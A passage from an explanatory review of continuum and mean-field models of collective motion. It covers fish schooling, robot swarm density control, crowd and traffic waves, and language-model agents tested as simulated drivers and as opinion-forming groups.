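where c₂ is the average product for agents two places apart. That is a new unknown, and the equation for c₂ would contain agents three places apart, so the modeller needs a closure. The pair approximation assumes that two agents with a common neighbour are related only through that neighbour, which here means c₂ = c². The equation then settles at c = 0.635, which reproduces exactly the 82% agreement between neighbours on the ring.

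The closure is exact in this steady state because the ring has no short loops. On a network with many triangles, two contacts of the same agent are often in contact with each other too, so c₂ = c² underestimates how much they agree. Bruna and colleagues' closure for short-range repulsion, described earlier, also keeps pairs and approximates triples. A network of unlike agents needs one equation per link, or 5,000 equations for a thousand agents with ten contacts each. If the agents differ mainly in degree, one can instead use one equation per degree, as the theory of cascades on networks does.

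Mean-field equations are commonly used to model epidemics, but they overestimate the spread. An infection spreads only along links between an infected and a healthy agent. Infected agents tend to have infected neighbours, so there are fewer such links than there would be if agents' states were independent. *Accuracy criterion for the mean-field approximation in susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemics on networks* (Van Mieghem and van de Bovenkamp, 2015) gives a criterion for judging whether the error is tolerable on a given network, based on the eigenvalues of the network's table of contacts.

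### A few individuals in a crowd

The earlier examples with an agent of weight 0.1 combined one individual with an average over the rest. Harms, Herty and colleagues (2025) use such a model in *Sparse control in microscopic and mean-field leader-follower models* to ask whether one agent can steer a crowd.

In the linear version, everyone moves towards the weighted average position M at the rate a(M − x). The leader, with weight w, also receives a control −k(M − c), where c is the target and k is positive. The followers' density f and the leader's position y obey

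∂f/∂t = −∂/∂x [a(M − x) f]

dy/dt = a(M − y) − k(M − c)

The pulls between agents cancel in the average, which leaves

dM/dt = −wk(M − c)

The crowd therefore approaches the target at the rate wk. Harms and colleagues set a = 0.04 and k = 0.1 and ran the model for 400 units of time. With w = 0.1, 2% of the initial distance remains at the end, and in their simulation the leader brought the followers to the target. If the controlled agent is one ordinary member of a crowd of 10,000, the average covers 0.4% of the distance, and in the corresponding simulation the control failed. Controlling a thousand ordinary agents would work as well as controlling the one leader of weight 0.1, because the rate depends on the total weight under control and not on the number of leaders.

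Harms and colleagues state that the control must satisfy k > 2a, but their proof multiplies an upper bound by a negative number, which reverses the inequality. The equation for M shows that any positive k works in the linear model. The linear pull is a more serious limitation because it grows with distance. A leader who starts at the crowd's average position of 3.5, with the target at 1, has to overshoot to about −1 to pull the others along. In a test where the pull weakened with distance, a controlled agent of ordinary weight left the crowd behind. Harms and colleagues did not test the heavier leader with this weaker pull.

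Holding followers at a desired density also takes a minimum mass of leaders. *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations* (2026) reviews conditions on this minimum for a model in which leaders repel followers. If the followers do not affect each other, the leaders' push at each place must equal D ∂(ln f)/∂x to balance the followers' random spreading, where f is the desired density and D is the strength of the spreading. A sharper formation or noisier followers therefore need more leaders, or more influential ones.

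Albi, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Micro-macro and macro-macro limits for controlled leader-follower systems*, derive a version with momentum. Each leader remains an individual, pulled partly towards a target and partly towards the followers' centre. The followers become a fluid with density ρ and velocity u:

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρu) = 0

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = F + (1/N) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ − x)(vᵢ − u)

The sum over the N leaders, with positions xᵢ and velocities vᵢ, aligns the followers with them. F combines the attraction and repulsion from leaders and other followers. The error measure sums the squared differences in the leaders' positions and velocities, in the followers' velocities, and in the distribution of followers. Albi and colleagues prove that, at any time up to T, this error is at most a constant times its starting value, where the constant does not depend on the number of leaders or followers. The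 model has no noise, so a close match at the start is enough to keep the error small up to T.

In a test with 100 leaders and between 10 and 10,000 followers, the squared errors were roughly inversely proportional to the number of followers. But the agents started at evenly spaced quantiles of a bell curve, so the test excluded the sampling error that a real crowd would have. The theorem also requires a smooth velocity u. The fluid has a single velocity at each place, the same closure that failed earlier for two crossing groups. In another test, the followers' density becomes infinite in finite time, and the theorem's guarantee ends at that point even with unlimited followers.

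### The methods compared

| Method | What it restores | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-size expansion | Fluctuations of the whole population around its average path | About d² extra equations for d averages | Near a critical point; from an unstable start; for rare jumps between stable states |
| Refined mean field | The 1/N shift in averages over many runs | About d² extra linear equations, and second derivatives of the model | With lasting cycles, several stable outcomes or very slow relaxation; for single runs |
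| Dean–Kawasaki equation on a grid | Fluctuations in space, including clusters that form and merge by chance | Many random runs on a grid, practical only in few dimensions | With less than about one agent per cell; less accurate where the density is near zero |
| Pair approximation | Correlations between neighbours | An equation for each kind of pair, or for each link if agents differ | On networks with many short loops; when correlations reach far beyond neighbours |
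| Individuals plus a density | The position and influence of particular agents | Separate equations for each individual, whom the modeller must choose in advance | When the followers are too few to average; in the fluid version, when their streams cross |

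## Laboratory experiments with fish and robots

Noise from a finite population usually blurs the result that the continuum equation predicts. Experiments with small groups of fish suggest that this noise can also create the collective behaviour, so a model without it predicts no schooling. In experiments with robots, engineers use a continuum equation to arrange the swarm, and the finite number of robots causes errors in the arrangement.

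### Alignment that weakens as the group grows

In *Noise-Induced Schooling of Fish*, Jhawar, Morris and colleagues (2019) filmed juvenile *Etroplus suratensis*, a cichlid from southern India and Sri Lanka, in groups of 15, 30 and 60. The fish were 1.5 to 3 cm long and swam in a round tank 180 cm across, in water 10 cm deep, so their movement was nearly two-dimensional. The team recorded about 3.5 hours of film for each group size. Software tracked every fish and computed its direction every 0.12 seconds.

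Jhawar and colleagues measured alignment as in the Vicsek model. They averaged the direction arrows of all the fish to get a vector m and took its length |m|, which is 1 when every fish swims the same way.

With 15 fish, the most common values of m had a length near 1. With 60 fish, the most common value was near zero, and with 30 there were peaks at both. Even so, 60 fish were not usually disordered, because far more of the possible arrows have a medium length than a length near zero, just as most of a dartboard lies outside the bullseye. Completely disordered motion was rare at every size, but strong alignment became less common as the group grew. In the Vicsek model, adding fish to a tank should have the opposite effect, because each fish would have more neighbours to average over.

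### The fitted equation

Jhawar and colleagues then fitted an equation for m directly to the recordings. Jhawar and Guttal (2020), in *Noise-induced Effects in Collective Dynamics and Inferring Local Interactions from Data*, explain the method. It sorts the moments of a recording by the current value of m. The average change in m from each starting value gives the systematic pull, and the average squared change over a short interval gives the strength of the noise. For the fish, the result was

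dm/dt = −2αm + √[(2β(1 − |m|²) + 4α)/N] ξ(t)

with α = 0.05, β = 2.0 and time in seconds. Here ξ stands for two independent white noises, one for each component of m. The noise shrinks as 1/√N, as the system-size expansion predicts for agents that act at random.

As N goes to infinity, only dm/dt = −0.1m is left. Any alignment then halves every seven seconds, and the fish never school.

In a small group, the noise overcomes this weak pull. Its variance is 4.2/N per second in each component when m = 0, but only 0.2/N when all the fish are aligned. In a disordered group of 15 fish, each component of m changes by about 0.5 within a second, while at |m| = 0.5 the pull reduces |m| by only 0.05 in the same time. These large random changes carry the group out of disorder. Once the fish are aligned, the changes are much smaller, so the group tends to stay aligned for a while. Noise of constant strength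 would only scatter m around zero.

One can solve the equation for its long-run behaviour. The probability density of the vector m is proportional to

(1.05 − |m|²)^(N/40 − 1)

The exponent is negative below 40 fish, where the density is highest when the fish are aligned, and positive above 40, where the density is highest at m = 0. This agrees with the change Jhawar and colleagues saw between 15 and 60 fish. The fitted equation lets |m| slightly exceed 1, which is impossible for real fish. The mean of |m|² is 42/(N + 40), and its square root gives the typical alignment in the table. The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the experiment.

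| Fish in the group | Typical alignment, fitted equation | Typical alignment if fish ignored each other |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 60 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

### Copying one fish at a time

A simple rule gives an equation of this form. Each fish sometimes turns at random and sometimes copies the direction of one other fish. Copying does not change m on average, because the direction a fish adopts and the direction it gives up both equal m on average. Only the random turns pull the group towards disorder. But a single act of copying changes m unless the two fish agree, so copying produces noise that is strongest when the group is disordered.

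In the terms of the majority-following model, an agent that copies one other adopts an opinion with a probability equal to the share of agents who already hold it, so a majority neither grows nor shrinks on average. Jhawar and Guttal give the example of ants that choose between two equally good nests, either at random or by copying another ant. A colony below a threshold size usually gathers in one nest, while a very large colony splits evenly.

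The result is different if three fish compare directions and the odd one out turns to follow one of the other two. The majority then grows on average. If these interactions are frequent enough, disorder becomes unstable and the school persists however many fish there are.

Jhawar and colleagues tested such rules by comparing the distribution of |m| in simulations with that in the real fish. For groups of 60, the relative entropy between the two was 0.05 when each simulated fish copied one other, 0.57 when it averaged the directions of two others, and 0.85 when it averaged four. When they allowed several kinds of copying at once, the best-fitting rates for copying that involved more than two fish were close to zero, though they say they could not rule out a small amount of it from the data.

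The best-fitting rates also varied with group size. The ratio of copying to random turning rose from about 17 in groups of 15 to 37 in groups of 60, whereas under a fixed rule it would be the same at every group size. Alignment therefore fell less steeply with N than a fixed rule predicts, which is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating to large shoals.

### Limits of the fish experiment

The tank's walls affect the fish's directions. At their average speed of 6 cm per second, the fish cross the tank in 30 seconds, and the recordings show a slow oscillation in m on about that timescale. As a check, Jhawar and colleagues discarded every frame in which any fish was within 15 cm of the wall, which removed up to 80% of the data for one group size. The fit gave the same α and a β of 1.85, compared with 1.92 after they removed the same number of frames at random. However, a fish that turns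 at the wall keeps its new direction for a few seconds, and removing the frames from those seconds too would have left too little data for a fit.

The estimated pull also depends on the time interval used to measure it, and Jhawar and Guttal describe the choice of interval as an unresolved problem. For the fish, the interval was 5.9 seconds, the same as the time constant with which correlations in m decay. If m decays exponentially with that time constant, it loses 63% of its value over the interval. Dividing this loss by 5.9 seconds gives a rate of 0.11 per second, close to the fitted 0.1, but the true rate of such a decay is 0.17 per second. With the higher rate and the same noise, the peak would move to disorder at about 24 fish instead of 40. Turning at the walls may account for some of the decay, so the true pull could lie between the fitted rate and the higher one.

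Jhawar and colleagues also filmed groups of 120 and 240 fish, and alignment continued to weaken as group size increased. They left these groups out of the fit because the fish spread over much of the tank and different parts of a group sometimes swam in different directions. A single m cannot describe such a group, and the assumption that any fish can copy any other becomes unrealistic.

Simulations show how much this assumption matters. In *Data-driven discovery of stochastic dynamical equations of collective motion*, Nabeel, Jadhav and colleagues (2022) simulated up to 80 moving agents that copy one neighbour within a fixed radius. The equation fitted to the simulations had the same form as the one for the fish, and noise again created the alignment. But when the radius was small, the variance of the noise fell more slowly than 1/N, whereas the fish data fit 1/N well. Nabeel and colleagues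 suggest that the fish may respond to others far enough away that the group is almost fully mixed, or that models of this kind are too simple for real fish.

Loscar, Baglietto and Vazquez (2021), in *Noisy multistate voter model for flocking in finite dimensions*, challenge the prediction for infinite N. In their simulations, each agent copies one other agent with a small random error. If agents can copy anyone, or if they stand still on a grid and copy their neighbours, any error destroys order in a large enough population. If they move through a plane and copy those nearby, order survives as N grows, as long as the error is below a threshold that rises with their speed. The fitted equation therefore does not show that a very large shoal of these fish would be disordered.

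The order parameter m also misses some kinds of collective motion. In *Noise-Induced Collective Memory in Schooling Fish*, Chan and Kanso (2025) simulated 100 fish that avoid, align with and approach their neighbours, with each response averaged over those neighbours. Depending on the distance over which the fish align, the group either swims in one direction or circles around its centre. A circling group has |m| near zero, as does a disordered one. Chan and Kanso also cite experiments in which groups of fish near tank walls have two collective states. They did not fit their model to the *Etroplus* data, so it is only a possible alternative explanation for those data.

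### From a target density to commands for robots

The designer of a robot swarm knows the desired collective state and has to find the rule that each robot should follow. In one method, called continuification, the designer derives an equation for the swarm's density from the robots' interactions, designs a control for that density, and then translates the control into a command for each robot.

Let ρ be the density of robots, ρ* the fixed density they should form, and V the velocity that results from their interactions, such as mutual repulsion. The controller adds a velocity U, so that

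∂ρ/∂t = −∇·[ρ(V + U)]

It sets U so that the right-hand side equals K(ρ* − ρ), where K is a positive number called the gain. The difference between the actual and desired densities then shrinks everywhere as e^(−Kt). Each robot receives the value of U at its position as its command.

In one dimension, this condition fixes the flow ρU up to a constant. In two dimensions, many flows produce the same change in density, because robots can circulate without changing it. In *Mixed Reality Environment and High-Dimensional Continuification Control for Swarm Robotics*, Maffettone, Liguori and colleagues (2023) choose a flow that does not swirl, so a computer can quickly solve the remaining equation at each step.

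The controller also turns the robots' positions into a density by replacing each robot with a small smooth hump and adding the humps together. Narrow humps leave the density lumpy, while wide ones blur the details of the formation.

In *Robust optimal density control of robotic swarms*, Sinigaglia, Manzoni and colleagues (2022) compute a velocity for every place in advance, so the robots need not communicate or estimate the density. They tested the method only in simulation. If robots follow precomputed velocities independently, the number in each region varies by chance. A region meant to hold a quarter of 100 robots would hold 25, give or take about four. A controller that measures the density can send robots to a region that has too few.

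### Trials with real and virtual robots

Maffettone and colleagues tested continuification in a mixed-reality experiment where four wheeled robots interacted with 96 virtual agents in an arena 2 metres square. Each robot measured about 11 by 10 cm. An overhead camera tracked the robots, and a central computer used the positions of all 100 agents to calculate their commands 20 times a second. The agents started on an even grid and had to form one or more clusters, either fixed or moving.

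In *Controlling the Collective Dynamics of Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems*, Maffettone (2024) reports the same four trials using a second measure, the squared difference in density divided by its largest value during the trial.

| Target | Reduction in relative entropy | Squared error left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed cluster | 95% | under 10% |
| Four fixed clusters | 60% | under 30% |
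| One moving cluster | 60% | about 50% |
| Two moving clusters | 50% | about 50% |

In theory the error should vanish, so Maffettone and colleagues looked for the cause of the remaining error by simulating the trials without physical robots. For the fixed targets, the density equation reached zero error but 100 simulated agents did not, so some of the error comes from the finite number of agents. The rest comes from noise in the measurements and from adapting the theory to real machines. Wheeled robots cannot move sideways, for example, and the theory assumes that an agent leaving one side of the arena reappears on the other.

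The effect of N depends on the dimension of the space. In Maffettone's simulations of 100 agents on a ring, the error for a single fixed cluster fell to zero, and the result was indistinguishable from that of the continuum model. In a square, some error remained for the corresponding task. A hundred agents cover a square more coarsely than a line, and when they split into four clusters, each cluster is only about five agents across.

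All four trials used 100 agents, so they do not show how the error changes with the number of agents. Maffettone writes that the loss of performance in finite swarms "has not been assessed". *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations* describes experiments with up to 100 robots, but these are the trials in which only four robots were real. Running the same task with 25, 100 and 400 agents would show how the error changes. Robots for a larger test already exist, as Maffettone and colleagues cite a platform that controls the formation of more than 1,000 small robots called kilobots.

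A test with more hardware used 20 real robots as leaders and 80 virtual followers. The followers wandered at random and moved away from the leaders, and nearly all of them ended inside the intended central region. Maffettone calls the results preliminary and gives pictures of the start and finish but no measured error.

Other mixed-reality experiments checked which pattern a swarm forms rather than how accurately it matches a density. *Delay Induced Swarm Pattern Bifurcations in Mixed Reality Experiments* (2020) used set-ups such as three real boats with 12 simulated robots. Depending on the conditions, the swarms travelled together, formed a ring or rotated, as theory predicts. *Interacting Swarm Sensing and Stabilization* (2021) reports preliminary tests, some with eight real robots, in which one swarm captured another that it met.

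### Limited sensing, disturbances and breakdowns

To calculate U exactly, the controller needs the density everywhere, but a robot may sense only its surroundings. *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations* reviews proofs that the swarm still reaches the target from any bounded set of starting states if the gain K is large enough. Outside disturbances or differences between robots leave some error, but increasing K enough can make it as small as desired.

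The main practical difference from the fish is that a designer can strengthen the robots' pull towards the target by raising K. The fish's pull towards disorder is only 0.1 per second, so the noise in a small group easily overcomes it. Raising K works only until the robots reach their top speed, which was about 0.8 metres per second for the four robots and 0.2 for the 20 leaders. The proofs are about the density equation, so they do not show how large K must be for a swarm of a given size.

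Robots don't need the central computer if each one estimates the whole density and repeatedly compares its estimate with those of the robots it can communicate with. *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations* reports that this works as well as central control, provided information can travel from any robot to any other. In a related task, a few herders with limited sensing drive many other agents to a goal. The number of herders needed grows more slowly than the number of agents they herd, but herding is less effective when those agents are too sparse.

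The mixed-reality trials provide little evidence about collisions or breakdowns. Virtual robots cannot crash, and the experiments with boats used virtual robots partly to avoid the risk of unpredictable interactions between real ones. Density control could compensate for a stalled robot by sending others to the place it should have reached, but Maffettone and colleagues did not measure this. The repulsion in their model stays limited however close two agents come, so it does not rule out contact. Methods that add safety limits to the density equation are still under development, and limiting density alone would not guarantee that individual robots stay apart.

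## Observations of crowds and road traffic

To test continuum equations outside the laboratory, researchers observe events that repeat, or they change one thing in a moving stream, such as the speed of a single car, and measure the effect. They rely on these methods because they cannot rerun the same rush hour or choose how many people attend a festival.

### Runners waiting to start

Marathon organisers split runners into groups called corrals. A line of staff walks in front of each corral, stopping and starting as space opens up ahead. In *Dynamic response and hydrodynamics of polarized crowds* (*Science*, 2019), Bain and Bartolo used the staff as a moving boundary and measured how the crowd behind them responded. The races were Chicago in 2016 and 2017, and Paris and Atlanta in 2017, according to *The physics of fluids explains how crowds of marathon runners move* in Science News.

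Whenever the staff moved or stopped, a change in speed and density travelled back through the corral. CNRS News' *A model for describing the hydrodynamics of crowds* reports that these waves covered hundreds of metres without weakening, while changes of direction died out within a few metres.

Suppose the runners walk at an average speed u₀ with density ρ₀, and a small change in speed δu travels backwards at speed c without changing shape. A row at distance d behind the front then does what the front did a time d/c earlier:

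δu(t, d) = δu(t − d/c, 0)

The number of runners stays the same, so the change in speed also determines the change in density:

δρ = −ρ₀ δu/(c + u₀)

If a stop travelled backwards through the crowd at c = 1 metre per second, it would reach a row 100 metres back after 100 seconds. For the same c, if the runners were initially moving at u₀ = 0.5 metres per second with a density of two per square metre, slowing by 0.3 metres per second would add 0.4 runners per square metre.

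Researchers can therefore use a value of c from one race to predict how another corral will respond to its staff. Bain and Bartolo based their full equation on conservation laws and symmetry, as Toner and Tu did for flocks, and inferred its coefficients from the measured waves. According to CNRS News, data from Chicago in 2016 helped them predict the motion of the crowd in Paris in 2017. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to one race, because the runners, the city and the movements of the staff were different. But the evidence covers only crowds whose members face the same way, want the same thing and change speed gently.

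The wave is also weak evidence of how individual runners behave. *Polarised crowd in motion* (Jena and Mishra, 2023) describes simulations of 500 to 7,000 agents that are driven forwards and repel each other at close range. These simple rules also produced waves that moved backwards, at a speed that did not depend on the number of agents.

### Circling in a packed square

About 5,000 people fill a square in Pamplona, Spain, for the opening of the San Fermín festival each July. Physics Today's *Dense crowds follow their own rules* (2025) describes how Bartolo and colleagues filmed the crowd at four festivals for a study in *Nature*. Above a density of about four people per square metre, groups of tens to hundreds of people began to move together in rough circles, returning close to where they started after 18 seconds.

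No isolated human movement has such a long period. The circles ran clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, and many people switched direction, so a shared habit such as dodging to the right cannot explain them.

Bartolo and colleagues describe the crowd by two quantities at each place: its velocity v and the force p with which people propel themselves. The force changes v, as in Newton's second law. The key term in the equation for p is proportional to

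−(p × v) × p

This equals −|p|² times the part of v perpendicular to p, so it turns p away from v. The force then pulls v around after it, and both keep turning. The direction of the circle depends on which side of v the force started on.

A simplified version shows how circling can begin at a threshold. In this version, the force has a constant strength |p|, M is the mass being pushed, γ is the friction and k is the strength of the turning term. Motion in a straight line is stable only if |p| < γ/√(kM). With a stronger force, any small angle between p and v grows until the crowd circles at speed 1/√(kM). Because this threshold is in the force, it does not explain why the observed threshold is a density of four people per square metre.

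The square fills gradually in the hour before the ceremony, so the researchers could watch the crowd cross the critical density at each festival. They could not separate the effect of density from that of excitement, which presumably also rises as the ceremony approaches. The model is also consistent with video of the 2010 Love Parade in Duisburg, Germany, although that footage is sparser and grainier.

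The physical origin of the turning term remains unclear. *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) models each pedestrian's legs and body separately and also obtains synchronized circling, with a period of about 12 seconds. Two different mechanisms can therefore produce similar motion. Observing how the crowd responds to a local push could reveal more, and Bartolo's team hopes to study this when musicians and security staff walk out through the crowd.

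### Who falls and who is hurt

A crowd of hundreds of people can weigh tens of tonnes, and nobody in it can stop it from hitting a wall. The side streets in Pamplona may relieve the pressure, according to Physics Today. The Love Parade crowd was in a narrow entrance with few ways out, and 21 people died. Watching for small oscillations might give organisers a warning, but nobody has yet built a working alarm that does this.

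Even an accurate equation for density and velocity would not identify the people in danger. *Microscopic dynamics at the Running of the Bulls (San Fermin Festival)* (2022) simulates individual runners in a street five metres wide. When the runners' desired speed was 3 metres per second, nobody fell at a density of one runner per square metre, but at two per square metre one runner fell and brought down those nearby, as in videos of the event. That first fall determines where the pile-up forms and who is in it, but a density equation averages over it.

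Averaging is also less useful in a sparse crowd, where people have room to pursue their own goals and one may be looking for a friend while another heads for the exit. Bartolo says that a continuum model does not suit a group of five people. Data are also limited. *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (2025) reports that field studies of dense crowds are rare, partly because data are hard to collect. It also describes large stop-and-go waves among pilgrims on the Jamaraat Bridge near Mecca, a pattern that researchers have studied much more closely in car traffic.

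### Counting cars

The basic continuum model of traffic dates from the 1950s. James Lighthill and Gerald Whitham, and independently Paul Richards, combined the conservation of cars with the assumption that the speed V depends only on the density ρ:

∂ρ/∂t + ∂Q/∂x = 0, with Q = ρV(ρ)

Here Q is the flow, the number of cars that pass a point per hour. The assumption about V is a closure. Where free traffic meets a jam, the density jumps, and the boundary moves at the speed

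s = (Q₂ − Q₁)/(ρ₂ − ρ₁)

Suppose 20 cars per kilometre approach a jam at 90 km/h, a flow of 1,800 cars an hour. In the jam, 100 cars per kilometre move at 10 km/h, a flow of 1,000 cars an hour. Then s = (1,000 − 1,800)/(100 − 20) = −10 km/h, so the back of the jam moves upstream at 10 km/h. The jam grows because 800 more cars arrive each hour than get through.

This formula follows from counting cars, so it holds however people drive. Measuring both flows and both densities and finding the predicted speed therefore confirms the measurements but does not test the theory of driving. The model can fail because it also assumes that speed depends only on density. Under that assumption, small disturbances in smooth traffic never grow, so the model cannot explain jams that appear without an external cause.

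Second-order models give the speed v an equation of its own. A common version from the 1970s is

∂v/∂t + v ∂v/∂x = (V(ρ) − v)/τ − (c²/ρ) ∂ρ/∂x

Drivers adjust towards V(ρ) over a time τ, and the last term slows them where the road ahead is denser. Small disturbances can now grow into waves. But the last term has the form of a gas pressure, and Carlos Daganzo objected in 1995 that cars do not behave like gas molecules. Some disturbances in this model travel at v + c, faster than the cars, so drivers respond to what happens behind them. The model can also make cars reverse. At the back of a stationary queue with an empty road behind it, V(ρ) and v are both zero but density rises in the direction of travel, so the last term pushes the rearmost cars backwards.

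In 2000, Aw and Rascle answered that the fault lay in the pressure term and not in second-order models as such. A driver should respond to the change in density seen from the moving car, instead of the difference in density between places. Their equation is

(∂/∂t + v ∂/∂x)(v + h(ρ)) = 0

where h increases with density. Together with the conservation of cars, it gives

∂v/∂t + (v − ρh′(ρ)) ∂v/∂x = 0

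In the corrected model, changes in speed travel at v − ρh′(ρ), which is never faster than the cars, and a stationary queue stays where it is. Later versions restore the term that pulls speeds towards V(ρ). Small disturbances then grow if V falls with density faster than h rises, so these versions can also produce stop-and-go waves.

### A jam without a bottleneck

Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues showed in 2008 that such waves need no external cause. In their experiment, as *Sustained Heterogeneity* (Qi and Guan, 2026) describes it, 22 people drove around a 230-metre circle and tried to keep a safe distance at about 30 km/h. Evenly spaced cars at equal speeds are a steady state of the 1950s model, but a jam formed and moved backwards around the circle at about 20 km/h.

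In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre ring. They found that one controlled car could damp the waves. It drove at close to the average speed of the traffic, letting a gap open when the car ahead sped up and using up that gap when that car braked. For each run, the table compares the period with waves to the best period under control.

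| Control of the one car | Standard deviation of speed, all cars (m/s) | Fuel use | Flow of cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, at a set speed | 3.31 → 0.64 | −42.5% | +14.1% |
| A trained human, at a set speed | 2.36 → 1.19 | −22.1% | +9.8% |
| Automatic, at its own recent average speed | 3.85 → 1.74 | −28.1% | −2.5% |

Choosing the best period makes the results look better than they were overall. In the first run, control at 6.5 metres per second reduced the variation only to 1.69. Control worked best at 7.5 metres per second, and a wave returned at 8.0, which was faster than the traffic. Stern and colleagues also did only one run of each kind, and they had told the other drivers to concentrate on closing gaps, which encourages waves.

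Switching the control on and off within a run helps to establish its effect. When the trained driver went back to normal driving, the standard deviation rose to 2.25, almost its original value. If the traffic had become smoother only because the other drivers improved with practice, it should have stayed smooth.

### Why one car can matter

In a single lane, each driver responds almost entirely to the car ahead and cannot overtake it, so one car's speed affects the cars behind it in turn. Its influence does not shrink as 1/N, as it would in a fully mixed population of N agents. A continuum model must therefore follow a controlled car separately, as a moving boundary that sets the speed of the traffic just behind it.

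Suppose each human driver amplifies a slow oscillation in speed by 5%, so that after 21 drivers it is 2.8 times as large. If the controlled car passes on only 30% of it, the oscillation shrinks to 84% of its previous size on each lap of the ring and eventually dies out. With these numbers, one controlled car can compensate for up to 24 human drivers, regardless of the total number of cars on the road. A longer road with more cars would therefore need more controlled cars, but still about one in 25.

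### A hundred controlled cars on a motorway

On a motorway, drivers can change lanes and escape the influence of a controlled car. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 100 controlled cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022. A central planner recommended speeds based on reports that each car sent every second and average speeds on stretches of road, which arrived about three minutes late. Software in each car then combined the recommendation with the distance and speed of the car ahead. Lee and colleagues list mean-field limits among the tools that informed the design, and *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) discusses the trial alongside limit equations for large populations.

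In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) used roadside cameras that tracked every vehicle to measure the effect of one of these cars on a single wave during the morning rush hour. The variance of speed was 19.6 m²/s² over the 1,400 metres ahead of the car and 9.4 m²/s², or 52% lower, over the 400 metres behind it. They also report results for equal distances ahead and behind, which show how far the effect reached.

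| Distance on each side of the car | Variance of speed behind, compared with ahead |
|---|---|
| 200 m | −74% |
| 400 m | −66% |
| 600 m | −62% |
| 800 m | −46% |
| 1,000 m | −23% |
| 1,400 m | +5% |

Oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the car, which fits the idea that human drivers gradually rebuild them.

A wave can also change on its own as it moves along a road, so traffic behind the car might have been smoother anyway. Hayat and colleagues looked at another lane without a controlled car, where the wave continued through the same stretch. This supports their conclusion, but they compared the lanes by eye, and the percentages come only from the controlled car's lane. With only one wave, they also could not measure how much the result would vary from day to day.

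Repeated passes with the controller switched on or off at random would supply that measure. Lee and colleagues instead built the system so that they could choose the next controller using data less than 24 hours old. This flexibility helps engineers improve the controllers, but makes it harder to tell whether a change in traffic between two days came from the controlled cars or from other differences between the days.

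### Language models as drivers

Qi and Guan simulated 22 cars on the 230-metre ring from Sugiyama's experiment and let a language model, GLM-4-Flash, adjust each car's target speed every half second. A separate safety layer prevented collisions. Stop-and-go waves formed and moved backwards at about 19 km/h, close to the wave speed Sugiyama measured with human drivers. The standard deviation of speed was 2.12 metres per second, compared with less than 0.001 when all the cars followed a standard car-following formula.

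The language model often responded differently to nearly identical situations. At one moment, three cars were travelling at about 8.3 metres per second with gaps of 5.0 to 5.5 metres. The model slowed two slightly and sped up the third. In dense traffic, such differences shrink the gaps until a car has to brake hard, and the braking spreads backwards. With only ten cars on the ring, no jam formed even when the language model drove them all.

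Qi and Guan also mixed the two kinds of driver among 22 cars. Jams formed in 3 of 10 runs with four language-model drivers, 6 of 11 runs with five, and all 10 runs with six. The runs with five ended either in free flow or in a jam, with no average speeds in between, so the mean over many runs is again a poor guide to any single run.

Adding random noise to the standard cars did not reproduce the waves, and the standard deviation of speed was at most 0.37 metres per second in the main tests. Reducing the randomness in the language model's output also made little difference. But the tests did not include a simple rule whose target speeds passed through the same safety layer, so they do not separate the effect of the language model from that of the layer. They also used only one language model, a lightweight one.

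Doubling both the length of the ring and the number of cars made the traffic more stable at the same density, which is also puzzling. Qi and Guan suggest that a wave loses more strength on each lap of a longer ring. However, any wave pattern that fits the short ring also fits twice around the long one, so a deterministic model that is unstable on the short ring must be unstable on the long one too. The comparison includes only 12 runs of the larger ring, too few to show how such traffic would behave on a long road.

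## Language-model agents in fully mixed groups

Researchers can directly measure how a language model responds to others, whereas they usually have to infer a fish's or a driver's response from the behaviour of the whole group. They show the model an invented state of the population, ask what it would choose, repeat the question many times and count the answers. This gives the response function of a single agent. They can then put that function into a mean-field equation and compare the equation's predictions with a simulation in which every agent is a separate call to the model.

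Populations of language-model agents also fit the assumptions of continuum models unusually well. Copies of one model with the same prompt are exchangeable, and each answer is sampled separately, so the noise is independent across agents.

Measuring how agents respond to each other is safer than guessing the rule they follow. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) tested a standard assumption that agents average the opinions they hear. The agents reached agreement, but the averaging rule correctly predicted whether they would end up for, against or neutral only 32% of the time, about as often as random guessing.

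### Majority-following in older models

*AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025; first released in 2024) tested ten language models from 2023 and 2024. Each of N agents holds one of two opinions with meaningless names, k and z. At each step, one agent sees a list of everyone else's opinions and states which opinion it supports. It has no memory of earlier steps. The two names swap at random during the run, so a slight preference for one letter cancels out.

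With 50 agents, nine of the ten models approximately followed the tanh rule from the majority-following example. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, leaned towards the minority when the split was nearly even. For most models, the conformity β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, fell as the group grew.

They then asked when a group becomes unanimous. In the continuum equation it never does, because even an agent who sees everyone else at +1 chooses −1 with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group that nearly agrees therefore has about N e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number is below one if

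β > (ln N)/2

The time to reach unanimity grows like ln N above this threshold and exponentially with N below it. A model's β falls as N grows while the threshold rises, and the critical group size is the N at which the two are equal. The values of β in the table follow from that definition, and the last column comes from solving m = tanh(βm).

| Model | Critical size | β at that size | Majority in the continuum equation |
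|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 | 99% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 | 99.9% |

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested, so the study gives only a lower bound on the group size at which β would fall to the threshold.

A group at its critical size is therefore far from disordered, since only about one agent disagrees with the rest. The majority disappears only when β falls below 1, which happened for some models in larger groups.

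### Repeats on newer models

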